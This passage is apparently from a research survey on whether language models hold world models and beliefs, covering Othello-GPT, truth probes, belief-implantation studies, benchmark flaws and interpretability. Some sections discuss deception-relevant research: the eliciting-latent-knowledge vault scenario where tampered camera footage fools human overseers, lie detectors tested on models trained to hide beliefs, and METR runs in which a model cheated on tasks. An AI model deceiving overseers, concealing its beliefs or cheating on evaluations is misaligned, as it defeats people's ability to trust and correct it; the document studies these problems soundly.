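### From games to ordinary text

Othello-GPT shows that next-token prediction can produce more than a list of surface correlations, but not that a language model trained on web text represents Poland in a comparable way. The networks that did best on the tests of continuations had learned from random games or random walks, which include moves that no sensible player or driver would make. Web text is more like championship games, because people write for a purpose and leave out most of what they could say, but it is far more plentiful and varied than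 any collection of Othello games.

Applying the same tests to language models is difficult because researchers need to know the hidden state. Vafa and colleagues applied them to a small logic puzzle in which three people sit in three seats. The hidden state was the set of seating arrangements that the clues so far left open. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but scored only 0.21 on compression. It often accepted a further clue after one set of clues and rejected it after another set that left the same arrangements open. Newer models may do better.

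The compression test would need changing for ordinary text, because a good predictor should expect different words after a news report than after a joke, even when both describe the same facts. Researchers would have to test whether the model draws the same conclusions about the facts from both, which is easier in a puzzle than in a corpus.

Freeborn sets language models aside for a related reason. He thinks they raise two separate questions: whether they understand human language, and whether this gives them an understanding of the world. Each requires its own kind of evidence. An Othello network raises only one such question, because there is no language between the moves and the board.

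### Whether a board is a world

Someone could object that the random games were never played on a board, since a program chose the moves. The rules and the list of moves completely determine the position, so the position could be seen as a complicated summary of the list. The network would then represent its data after all.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model doesn't answer this objection. They distinguish the world from the data and complain that research on probes doesn't always do so. But the experimenter decides what to call the world, and the requirement that a world model be learned excludes only simple functions of the input. The position on an Othello board is a complicated function of the moves, so it can meet the requirement even if it only summarizes them.

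Still, the board position is a reasonable target. The network's states can misrepresent it, and the rules of Othello determine when they do, regardless of which moves are common. In this respect the board is like the programs and formal proofs that developers use to train language models. It is part of the world in the same sense as a chess problem or a theorem.

The bigger limitation is that the records in these experiments are always accurate. Every Othello game is legal, every training route follows real streets and every orbit obeys the simulation. An Othello position can't change unless the list of moves does, whereas Poland could move its capital while the texts about it stayed the same. So these experiments can show that a network represents the structure behind its sequences, but not what it would do when the sequences are wrong.

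Researchers could add errors to the records. Suppose Black opens on C5, but the record says D6. White replies on C6, and Black then plays on D6, which is legal in the real game. The record now lists D6 twice, so at least one entry must be wrong, and later moves can help show which. They could train a network on many games with occasional errors like this, then use a probe to see which board its activations match as more moves are recorded. If the activations came to match the real board, with a disc on C5, and if changing that disc in the activations changed the predicted moves, the network would be using the record as fallible evidence about a game.

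## Whether a model's beliefs track the facts or what people say

To believe something is to represent it, take it to be true and act accordingly. Someone can represent Kraków as the capital of Poland while only wondering whether it is, but if they believed it, they might go there to visit the parliament. An Othello network that detected a faulty record would likewise treat one board as the real one and predict moves from it, whatever the record implied. In a language model, a belief would be an internal representation of the world that the model treats as accurate and uses to produce its output.

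Language models have to represent many claims that they don't believe. A model that answers "no" when asked whether Kraków is the capital of Poland has processed the claim in order to reject it. So finding a claim in a model's activations doesn't show that the model believes it.

### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that the model uses in working out what to write. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't carry over. Economists, for example, can pay people for accurate forecasts. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability *x* of rain and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup> dollars if it rains and 1 − *x*<sup>2</sup> dollars if it doesn't. If she really thinks the probability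 is *p*, she expects to receive

*p*[1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup>] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*<sup>2</sup>) = 1 − *p* + *p*<sup>2</sup> − (*x* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>

which is highest when *x* equals *p*, so she does best by being honest. A language model can't receive the money, and it isn't clear that it would care about it. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a forecaster's brain.

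Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for belief, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees. They leave open whether any language model has states that meet the criteria well enough to count as beliefs.

**Accuracy.** The state should be right about most settled questions that the model is in a position to answer, because true beliefs should help explain why the model succeeds at its tasks. A state that was wrong about half the world's capitals would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein find it defensible, but hard to test, to require instead that the model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data. In the story about Poland, a model trained just before the capital moved would have a reasonable but false belief about it. The model could still meet the accuracy criterion, which applies to a large set of questions and not to each answer.

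**Coherence** requires a model that strongly believes that Paris is in France to strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. The model should also believe "the cup is to the right of the dog" as strongly as "the dog is to the left of the cup", because the two sentences mean the same thing.

**Uniformity** requires that the same method of reading the model's state work for cities, numbers and any other subject. A direction in activation space fails if it separates true from false statements about numbers but not about cities, or if true and false are reversed for cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion is for researchers' benefit. A model could track truth differently for each subject, and it would then in some sense have beliefs that nobody could easily read.

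The model has to **use** the state. In an earlier paper, the same two philosophers imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own predictions. A probe could similarly extract true answers from activations that the model uses in some other way. To test this, researchers could push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, it was probably using the state. Tests like this are harder to design than tests on a game board, because accurate beliefs help a model that is trying to deceive people as much as one that is trying to inform them.

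### What else a "truth" direction could mark

If a probe finds a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, that direction might mark truth, or it might mark what people commonly assert. The two are hard to distinguish because nearly every statement that researchers can confidently label as true, such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", is also one that people commonly assert.

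*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists properties other than truth that a probe might find, such as being true and commonly believed, being true or asserted in textbooks, and being believed by some particular person. Better datasets can exclude some of these but not all, because researchers can only use statements whose truth value they are sure of. They can't include "humans have free will" or a disputed claim about the minimum wage, even though a model's opinion on such claims would be interesting to know.

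Coherence doesn't solve the problem, as Levinstein and Herrmann show with a simple identity. For any statement *x* and any property *P* that it might have,

Pr(*x* and *P*) + Pr(not *x*, or not *P*) = 1

So a probe could assign a sentence the probability that it is both true and commonly believed, and assign the sentence's negation the probability that the original sentence is not both, and these probabilities would still add up correctly.

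This probe, however, would measure a different property in each of the two sentences. If it measured "most people believe this" in both, a coherence test would sometimes detect the problem. Hardly anybody believes that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, and hardly anybody believes that it isn't, so both sentences would score low although one of them is true. Majority belief can also be inconsistent when claims are combined. If 60 of 100 writers assert A and 60 assert B, but only 20 assert both, then a majority asserts each claim but not both together.

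A broad enough coherence test could therefore provide evidence against the hypothesis that a direction represents common opinion. It can't rule out that the direction represents what one consistent speaker would say, because that speaker's assertions would satisfy the same coherence rules as true statements. Researchers can rule that out only by testing cases where the speaker is wrong.

### The early truth probes

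In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Their 6,084 statements covered six subjects, including animals, companies and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, to check that it had learned something more general than facts about particular subjects. The probes did well on the subjects they hadn't been trained on.

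Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method for LLaMA 30b, a larger model, and also got good results, with accuracies from 69% to 97% on subjects left out of training. They then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which were rare in the original datasets. Probes that scored 81% to 83% on scientific facts scored 37% to 41% on the negated versions, where guessing would give about 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored just under 20%, so these probes responded to negation but didn't handle it correctly. After training on the affirmative versions of the same facts and on 550 negated statements about companies, the probes still scored only 53% to 60%.

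The probes had probably learned some property that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann add that a probe learns to predict the labels people provide, which may be wrong. One statement labelled true was that humans have five senses, which is commonly said but debatable. If enough labels follow popular opinion instead of the facts, a probe for popular opinion will score better than a probe for truth.

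Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method takes pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and trains a probe to give the two members probabilities *p*<sub>+</sub> and *p*<sub>−</sub> that minimise

(1 − *p*<sub>+</sub> − *p*<sub>−</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + min(*p*<sub>+</sub>, *p*<sub>−</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 every time. Neither term depends on which statements are true. The second term also pushes the probe towards certainty, whatever the model's own confidence, because the pair 0.6 and 0.4 incurs a penalty of 0.16, whereas 0.99 and 0.01 incurs 0.0001.

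Burns and colleagues reported accuracies that were often above 80%, and slightly better than the models' own answers. But the average was only 62% for GPT-J, the one model they tested that had the same basic design as later chatbots. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b, the probes had a very low penalty but were only 50% to 57% accurate, hardly better than chance. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had mostly learned to detect negation, which also satisfies the formula.

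Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded to the failures of coherence by looking for directions that work across different kinds of sentence. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, they also asked a model whether statements were true while altering its activations along the direction they had found, to test whether the model used it. But the best direction for affirmative statements about cities seemed to differ from the best one for negated statements, which Herrmann and Levinstein call weak evidence against uniformity. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identify three flawed assumptions in existing probing methods and propose a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes.

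### The diamond and the camera

A probe that handled negation perfectly might still track what people think rather than what is true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using a thought experiment about a vault that holds a diamond.

An AI system operates the vault's locks and other machinery, which are too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in a plan (a proposed series of actions) and video from a camera, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond still seems to be there. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and people would approve them because the diamond would still seem to be there in the video.

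The predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because it also predicts that someone will tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the predictor has the information people need. They propose adding a second component, the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weaker system runs the vault and they can tell what happened from the video and the actions.

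At least two reporters would do perfectly in this training. The "direct translator" finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and says that. In the easy cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same penalty, and more examples of the same kind won't help training favor one over the other. In the hard cases, where people can't tell that someone has tampered with the camera, only the direct translator gives the right answer.

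Labellers' mistakes make the problem worse because they lead training to favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people label 1,000 videos and a trick fools them five times, the simulator reproduces all 1,000 labels, while the translator reproduces only 995.

The two reporters correspond closely to the two readings of a truth direction, and a truth probe trained on labelled statements is a simple reporter. A small probe could hardly simulate a person by itself. But a language model learns to predict what people write, so its activations may already contain a state for what most people would say, and the probe could read that state.

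To keep the thought experiment simple, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a network of variables linked by probabilities, and that some of these variables specify where the diamond is. They acknowledge that a real system would be messier, and think this would probably make the problem harder. But the network trained on planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly and still did badly on simple quantities calculated from the state of the planets. A predictor like that might forecast the video without having any state for the diamond's location that a reporter could translate.

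Researchers can test reporters on real models if they know what a model believes and can get it to say something else. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors. On models that had merely been told to lie, all four improved as the models became more capable. He also tested them on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, which he verified from the reasoning the models wrote out before answering. On these models, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a detector that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly, Cooney says, because he had chosen beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

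### Models that play historical characters

If a "truth" direction marks what a speaker would say, it should change when the model plays a different speaker. Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), using ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five general types of person from the past. For each character, they collected 120 "era-believed" claims, which are false claims that the character would probably have accepted. For Darwin, one such claim is that light waves travel through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They compared these with 120 "era-false" claims, which are false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Since both kinds are false, any difference between them must come from something other than their truth.

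The main model was Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers either told it to play the character, gave it biographical facts in the prompt, or trained it further. Ordinary fine-tuning used 300 questions answered in character. A more elaborate method, Open Character Training, taught the model a written description of the character's outlook and then trained it on self-descriptions in the character's voice. For comparison, they trained another copy on bad medical advice, which tends to cause emergent misalignment, where a model behaves badly in many unrelated ways.

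Truth probes measured belief on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The model was also made to assert a false claim and then challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, it was asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning as a character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
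| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row covers different claims from the other two rows. Its probe score is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, while its other figures cover a wider range of falsehoods.

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model speak convincingly as the character but hardly changed the probe scores. When challenged, the model easily gave up the character's false beliefs, often while staying in character. It didn't give way to every challenge, since it defended 65% of the claims that were true and accepted in the character's time. Its behaviour therefore depended on whether the claims were true by present-day standards. The character's opinions also had some effect, because the model defended only 0.5% of the claims considered false in the character's time.

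Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate era-believed claims from era-false ones. The probe's direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, which suggests that the model represents what the character would endorse separately from whatever the truth probe measures. This is good evidence against the hypothesis that the truth direction simply marks what the current speaker would say.

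The study's results are no evidence against the hypothesis that the direction marks common opinion. The facts and present-day opinion agree about every claim in the study (modern texts mostly deny, for example, that light travels through an aether), so a model that marked statements according to what present-day writers assert would give the same results. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, and that claims people believed in a past era are more plausible than the falsehoods they used to train the probes.

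The other kinds of training make the speaker hypothesis harder to dismiss entirely. Bad medical advice contains no evidence about historical atrocities, yet training on it raised the scores of claims that deny them. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that this training changes the model's worldview, whereas role-play only selects a character the model already contains. The results are also consistent with a score that depends partly on what kind of speaker the model has become. After Open Character Training, the model denied modern truths more often, and the probe gave lower scores to truths the character would have rejected. But the scores fell only when the researchers retrained the probe on the altered model, so the fall is less certain than the change in behaviour.

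### Implanted facts

Researchers can make text and facts disagree by writing false text themselves. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. Some were plausible, such as an invented decision by the golfer Dustin Johnson. Others were technical falsehoods that sound right, and a few contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

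- a system prompt, chosen as the most effective of 20 that another AI model had written to be as convincing as possible
- direct edits to the network's weights
- further training on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents that took the claim to be true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages

A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F, should use that belief in related tasks as well as repeat it. To test this, researchers asked models for code to control an oven and for an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models given the false claim in a prompt and models trained on documents containing it both used it in tasks like these, but editing a model's weights to implant the claim worked badly.

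Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria don't cover whether a belief lasts, and they doubt that the field is ready for a criterion about change over time. Slocum and colleagues count robustness as part of deep belief. They told models that their training had included a falsehood and to reason from first principles, and they had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The methods differed more under these challenges. Models trained on documents usually held on to the claim and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, while prompted models often gave up the claim. Letting a reasoning model trained on the documents think for longer made almost no difference.

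*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches by training models on a few hundred documents per claim to believe whatever facts are listed in a special section of the prompt. It reports that this works better than an ordinary prompt, but that the models still abandon these beliefs when challenged repeatedly, unlike models trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim.

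The probe results in the study by Slocum and colleagues cast doubt on truth probes. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the correct ones as false, both for models trained on documents and for models that had only read a prompt. But the prompted models often abandoned the same claims when challenged. The probe seems to have detected what the prompt presented as true, whether or not the model was committed to it. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompts changed their probe scores very little, possibly because their prompts only assigned the model a character, whereas those of Slocum and colleagues contained arguments that a claim was true.

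A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted claims. The researchers trained probes specifically to separate false claims from true ones, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the false claims. The invented documents contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have relied on traces of that wording.

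The model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the mistakes in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, this is a failure of coherence, and it isn't clear which response, if either, reflects what the model believes.

These experiments show that false text can change what a model treats as true, but the resulting beliefs may still be about the world rather than about text. A person who learned to cook from forged recipe books would believe that cakes bake at 450°F, and that belief would be about cakes. A belief can be about the facts and still fail to track them when all the available evidence is false. The model used the claim in tasks that don't involve reporting what anyone has written, such as programming an oven, which is some reason to think that its belief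 is about ovens.

In one transcript, the reasoning model wrote that 350°F is the common advice but still chose 450°F. So it can distinguish what people usually say from what it gives as the right temperature. This evidence is only suggestive, because the invented documents may have described 350°F as a common mistake, in which case the model could have learned the whole contrast from them.

The claims that were hardest to implant also don't show whether a model's beliefs track the facts or what people say. The inverse cube law conflicts with both the facts and nearly everything the model had read about gravity, so either conflict could explain why it was hard to implant. Slocum and colleagues studied isolated claims and don't know whether their results extend to connected systems of belief or to more capable models.

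### Competing answers and reliable sources

People don't treat all testimony alike, and a model that used text as evidence about the world shouldn't either. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, as part of a study of how competing answers develop while a model reasons. Their wider aim was to test one proposed indicator of consciousness, though they don't claim that the models are conscious.

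The researchers gave two models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, questions the models could answer correctly, together with a false answer. One prompt, for instance, cited Encyclopedia Britannica as saying that Fiat made a car that was actually made by Nissan. At many points in the model's reasoning, the researchers copied its activations into a separate run on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", replacing those at the "x". If the text that followed mentioned Nissan, they counted Nissan as present at that point. An answer's "belief dominance" is the share of points at which it is present. The table gives the median dominance of the true answer minus that of the false one, so a positive number means the true answer dominates.

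| How the prompt presents the false answer | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| In an unrelated remark | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| As a claim in an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| As a plain assertion | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| As a claim in Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |

As expected, the false claim had more effect on both models when it was credited to Britannica than when it was credited to Reddit. Most of this difference came from the Reddit credit weakening the claim. Compared with stating the claim without a source, crediting it to Reddit reduced its effect by 0.13 for Gemma and 0.06 for Llama, while crediting it to Britannica increased its effect by only 0.05 and 0.01. For both models, whether the prompt asserted the false answer at all mattered much more than the source it named.

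To test whether dominance affects the final answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took activations that encoded the answer a model had not chosen and added them to its later reasoning. On factual questions, this moved the scores of the two answers in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, though the shift did not necessarily change the model's answer. The models could also learn from examples to predict how dominant an answer was in their own activations. They were right 42% to 54% of the time on factual questions, where chance is 33%.

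This is reasonable evidence that the states guide output, as Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use requires, but weaker evidence that they are beliefs. A state from which "Fiat" can be read might belong to the thought that Fiat made the car or the thought that it didn't. The researchers average over all of the model's reasoning so that passing mentions count for less, but if a model argued against Fiat at length, the name would still be present at many points. The researchers define belief by its role in guiding output, regardless of truth, so they don't test for accuracy. Their method also can't compare more than two answers or detect a belief that can't be put briefly into words.

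The experiment also covers only sources named in a prompt, not how models weigh conflicting sources during training. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research on training, in which some studies found that models favour the claim that occurs more often and others found that they favour sources that look trustworthy. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, and the training data contained one official announcement of the move and a thousand old web pages naming Warsaw, a model that favoured the more frequent claim would answer "Warsaw", while one that gave enough weight to the official source would answer "Kraków".

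A model can learn even a preference for good sources from text alone. Other writers seldom contradict an encyclopaedia and often contradict anonymous posts, so a model might trust Britannica because it is usually right about the world or because it usually agrees with what other people write. One way to tell which is to use a source that most writers dismiss but whose predictions keep coming true in later reports. If the model came to trust that source over the majority, its trust would be based on the source's record of being right.

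## Benchmark scores and mechanistic evidence compared

Most published evidence about language models' knowledge comes from benchmarks rather than from probes or interventions. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a rule for scoring a system's outputs. For example, a geography benchmark might consist of questions about the capitals of 200 countries, with a mark for each answer that matches the key.

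### What a score records

A benchmark score is a data model in van Fraassen's sense. The individual marks are the measurement outcomes, and the score summarises them, much as a table of average times summarises stopwatch readings. Each mark also depends on another record, the answer key, which somebody compiled from other sources, because marking compares a system's outputs with this key rather than with the world.

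On a test of capital cities, a model that represents countries should score about the same as one that represents only what people write about them, because the facts and the written record agree about nearly every capital. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and nobody updated the answer key, "Warsaw" would still count as correct. Even with a correct key, that one question would change the score on a 200-question test by only half a percentage point.

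Faulty marking can affect far more than one question in 200. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems. In each, a system has to repair an existing program, and the repair counts only if it passes a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that at least 59.4% of these problems had tests that reject correct repairs. That is 82 problems, so a programmer who made every repair correctly could still fail about 16% of the benchmark.

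The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original repair can pass a test that rejects other correct repairs, so part of a very high score may come from memorization. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark, consists of very difficult mathematics problems with definite answers. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. A benchmark's makers can evidently work through a problem again and conclude that the recorded answer is wrong, just as van Fraassen's deer scientist can withdraw her graph. The new answer is also a record, but they have better reason to trust it.

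The scoring rule can matter even more than the key. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, estimates how long a task a model can complete. It measures the length of a task by the time *t* that skilled people need for it, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the AI model has a 50% chance of success. The curve is a surface model because it smooths the results and estimates success rates at lengths METR never tested.

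In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave a time horizon of more than 270 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as successes, and 11.3 hours if they don't. Both figures come from the same runs, but someone has to decide what counts as success before there is a data model to fit a curve to. The larger figure is also doubtful because METR had already warned, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

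### Systems that a score can't tell apart

Even if a benchmark were marked perfectly, its scores wouldn't show how a system arrives at its answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that imitates intelligence by looking up its replies in an enormous table. If the table covered every conversation up to a certain length, nobody could tell the machine from a person in a conversation that short. Yet it seems wrong to say that the machine thinks about what it is saying. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a sceptical view that language models approximate Block's machine.

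No language model could store a reply to every possible conversation, as Block's machine does, because there are far too many. But a table of repairs for SWE-bench Verified needs only 500 rows. A model that had memorised them all would be a small version of Block's machine for that benchmark, whatever else it could do. Scores on new problems are therefore much better evidence than scores on published ones.

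Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, gives a practical example of two systems that ordinary scores can't distinguish. She trained two simple models to infer temperature from other sensors. Both used humidity readings, but each also used chemical sensors that the other lacked. On later data, the models had similar error sizes, similarly good uncertainty estimates, and similar sensitivity to added noise. Even so, the gap between their outputs varied systematically with the true temperature.

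Suppose one model reads 2 degrees too high at 30°C and 2 degrees too low at 10°C, and another does the opposite. Both have an average squared error of 4 at these temperatures, but their readings differ by 4 degrees at each one.

Žliobaitė argues that when models trained to measure the same quantity disagree like this, nobody should treat their outputs as measurements of it, even if the outputs are useful predictions. Van Fraassen similarly requires that different ways of determining a quantity agree. The disagreement isn't surprising, since Žliobaitė deliberately gave the models different sensors. An ordinary thermometer could show which model was closer at any given moment, but someone who saw only the average errors would have no reason to check.

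More detailed tests of outputs can expose a difference like the one between these two models, or the false streets in a taxi model that almost always predicts legal turns. But if Block's table were complete, no test of the machine's replies could expose it, so researchers would have to look inside the machine.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Some philosophers would deny that we need to look inside a system to determine what it believes. Daniel Dennett held that a system has a belief if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief, an approach he called the intentional stance. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, react and think in the ways that people associate with the belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Schwitzgebel has also proposed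 a modified notion, "belief*", which avoids questions about consciousness.

On either view, a benchmark score is weak evidence of belief because it covers only one kind of behaviour. Someone who believes that Kraków is the capital of Poland will say so in a quiz, but will also travel there to see the parliament and refuse a bet on Warsaw. It matters more whether a system's answers, bets and decisions are consistent with one another.

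In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this on a range of models. They used 500 cases from each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players in the party game Werewolf who might secretly be the werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For each case they used 16 prompts. Some asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision or a bet that depended on it.

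They then assumed that a single number *z*, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 responses. Some prompts set a threshold τ and told the model to act if the probability was above it. For these they used the formula

logit P(act) = α + *β*[logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

where logit(*x*) is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), α is a general leaning towards acting, and *β* measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief. With a threshold of one third, no leaning and *β* = 4, a model acts 99% of the time if its degree of belief is 0.6, and 16% of the time if it is 0.25. With *β* = 0.5, the figures are 63% and 45%, and the belief is much less useful for predicting what the model will do.

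For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the responses predicted the others well, typically explaining 60% to 90% of the variation. Less capable models were much harder to predict. For the best models, the formula also worked on a domain that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. Smolin and Wilder claim only that the notion of belief is useful for predicting these models, not that belief consists in such a pattern. They also found that a model's degree of belief can change while it reasons, so it sometimes matters whether one attributes a belief to a model or to a single run of it.

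These results are better evidence of belief than any single score, but they do not show what the belief is about. Smolin and Wilder interpret *z* as a belief about the patient. The formula would fit equally well if the model estimated what a doctor would write about the patient and based every decision on that estimate. The simpler explanation that the model repeats common phrases is less plausible, because hardly anyone has written about whether a particular player in a particular game is the werewolf.

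### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain AI systems' behavior in terms of their internal workings. Chalmers argues that researchers should aim for propositional interpretability, which means finding a system's attitudes towards propositions. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a system that represents "kill humans" and one that represents "don't kill humans" use the same two concepts. Knowing the proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have one as its goal.

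Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, which would produce a running list of a system's most important attitudes. An entry might read "Judges, with credence 0.97, that Warsaw is the capital of Poland". He thinks that no existing method can produce such a log but that several could contribute to one.

Causal tracing is one source of mechanistic evidence. Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer, and restored the original activations at different points to see which ones brought back "Paris". Apart from the last step before the output, restoring activations in certain middle layers had the largest effect. When researchers altered such a layer to make the model output "Rome", it also produced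 text advising people to fly to Rome to see the tower.

The travel advice suggests that the change affected more than one stock phrase. But if the edited model now believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, one would expect it to complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", and it didn't. As Chalmers points out, the method also tests only one prearranged fact at a time, whereas a thought log would have to include beliefs nobody had thought to look for.

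Sparse autoencoders allow a more open search. Each is a second network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. In the study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Chalmers discusses, the largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at a time. Slightly under half seemed to have a meaning recognisable to people, but the researchers relied on Claude to interpret them. A list of active features is also not a list of beliefs, because it doesn't show which features belong together in a proposition.

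Beckmann and Queloz use the best-known of these features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, to illustrate what they call conceptual understanding. The feature responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and it reaches its highest values only for that bridge. When researchers held it at ten times its usual maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the feature guides the model's output, and suggest that misapplying the feature in this way can count as an error because training gave it a function. The evidence shows that the feature isn't tied to the words "Golden Gate Bridge", but it is less clear that the feature represents the bridge itself, since the descriptions and pictures are all records that people made.

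They distinguish two further kinds of understanding, of facts and of principles. A model might store a fact as a link between features, so that activating the bridge feature also activates the San Francisco feature. They speculate that a feature for the year 1900 could block this link, because the bridge didn't exist then, but know of no study that has tested this. The same test would be worth trying with Poland's capital. If a date feature switched a model's answer from Warsaw to Kraków, the model would at least be treating the capital as something that can change.

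Beckmann and Queloz's evidence for principles includes "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to solve new examples long after it has memorised its training examples. Its internal workings usually become simpler at the same time. The network's score on its training examples can be the same before and after, so different mechanisms can produce the same score. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a single language model contains many kinds of mechanisms, from memorised passages to general rules, and that it is a mistake to place the whole model at one level.

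### Explanations that fit too easily

Internal evidence can also be less informative than it looks. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check whether a probe's success comes from the network or from the probe itself. Suppose researchers label each city name red or blue by coin toss and train a probe to recover the labels from a network's activations. The network contains no information about the coin tosses, so if the probe gets 90% right on new sentences about the same cities, it must have memorised which label goes with which name. If the same kind of probe gets 95% right on whether each city is a capital, that is little evidence that the network represents which cities are capitals. The evidence would be much stronger if the probe had scored only 55% on the coin tosses.

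*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to depend on the people's emotions. This happened because the analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false positives.

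The paper collects similar results from AI research. For instance, sparse autoencoders have found apparently meaningful features in networks with random weights. To guard against this, the paper recommends applying the same method to many randomised copies of a network. If *B* is the number of copies and *k* is the number that do at least as well as the real network, then

*p* = (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1)

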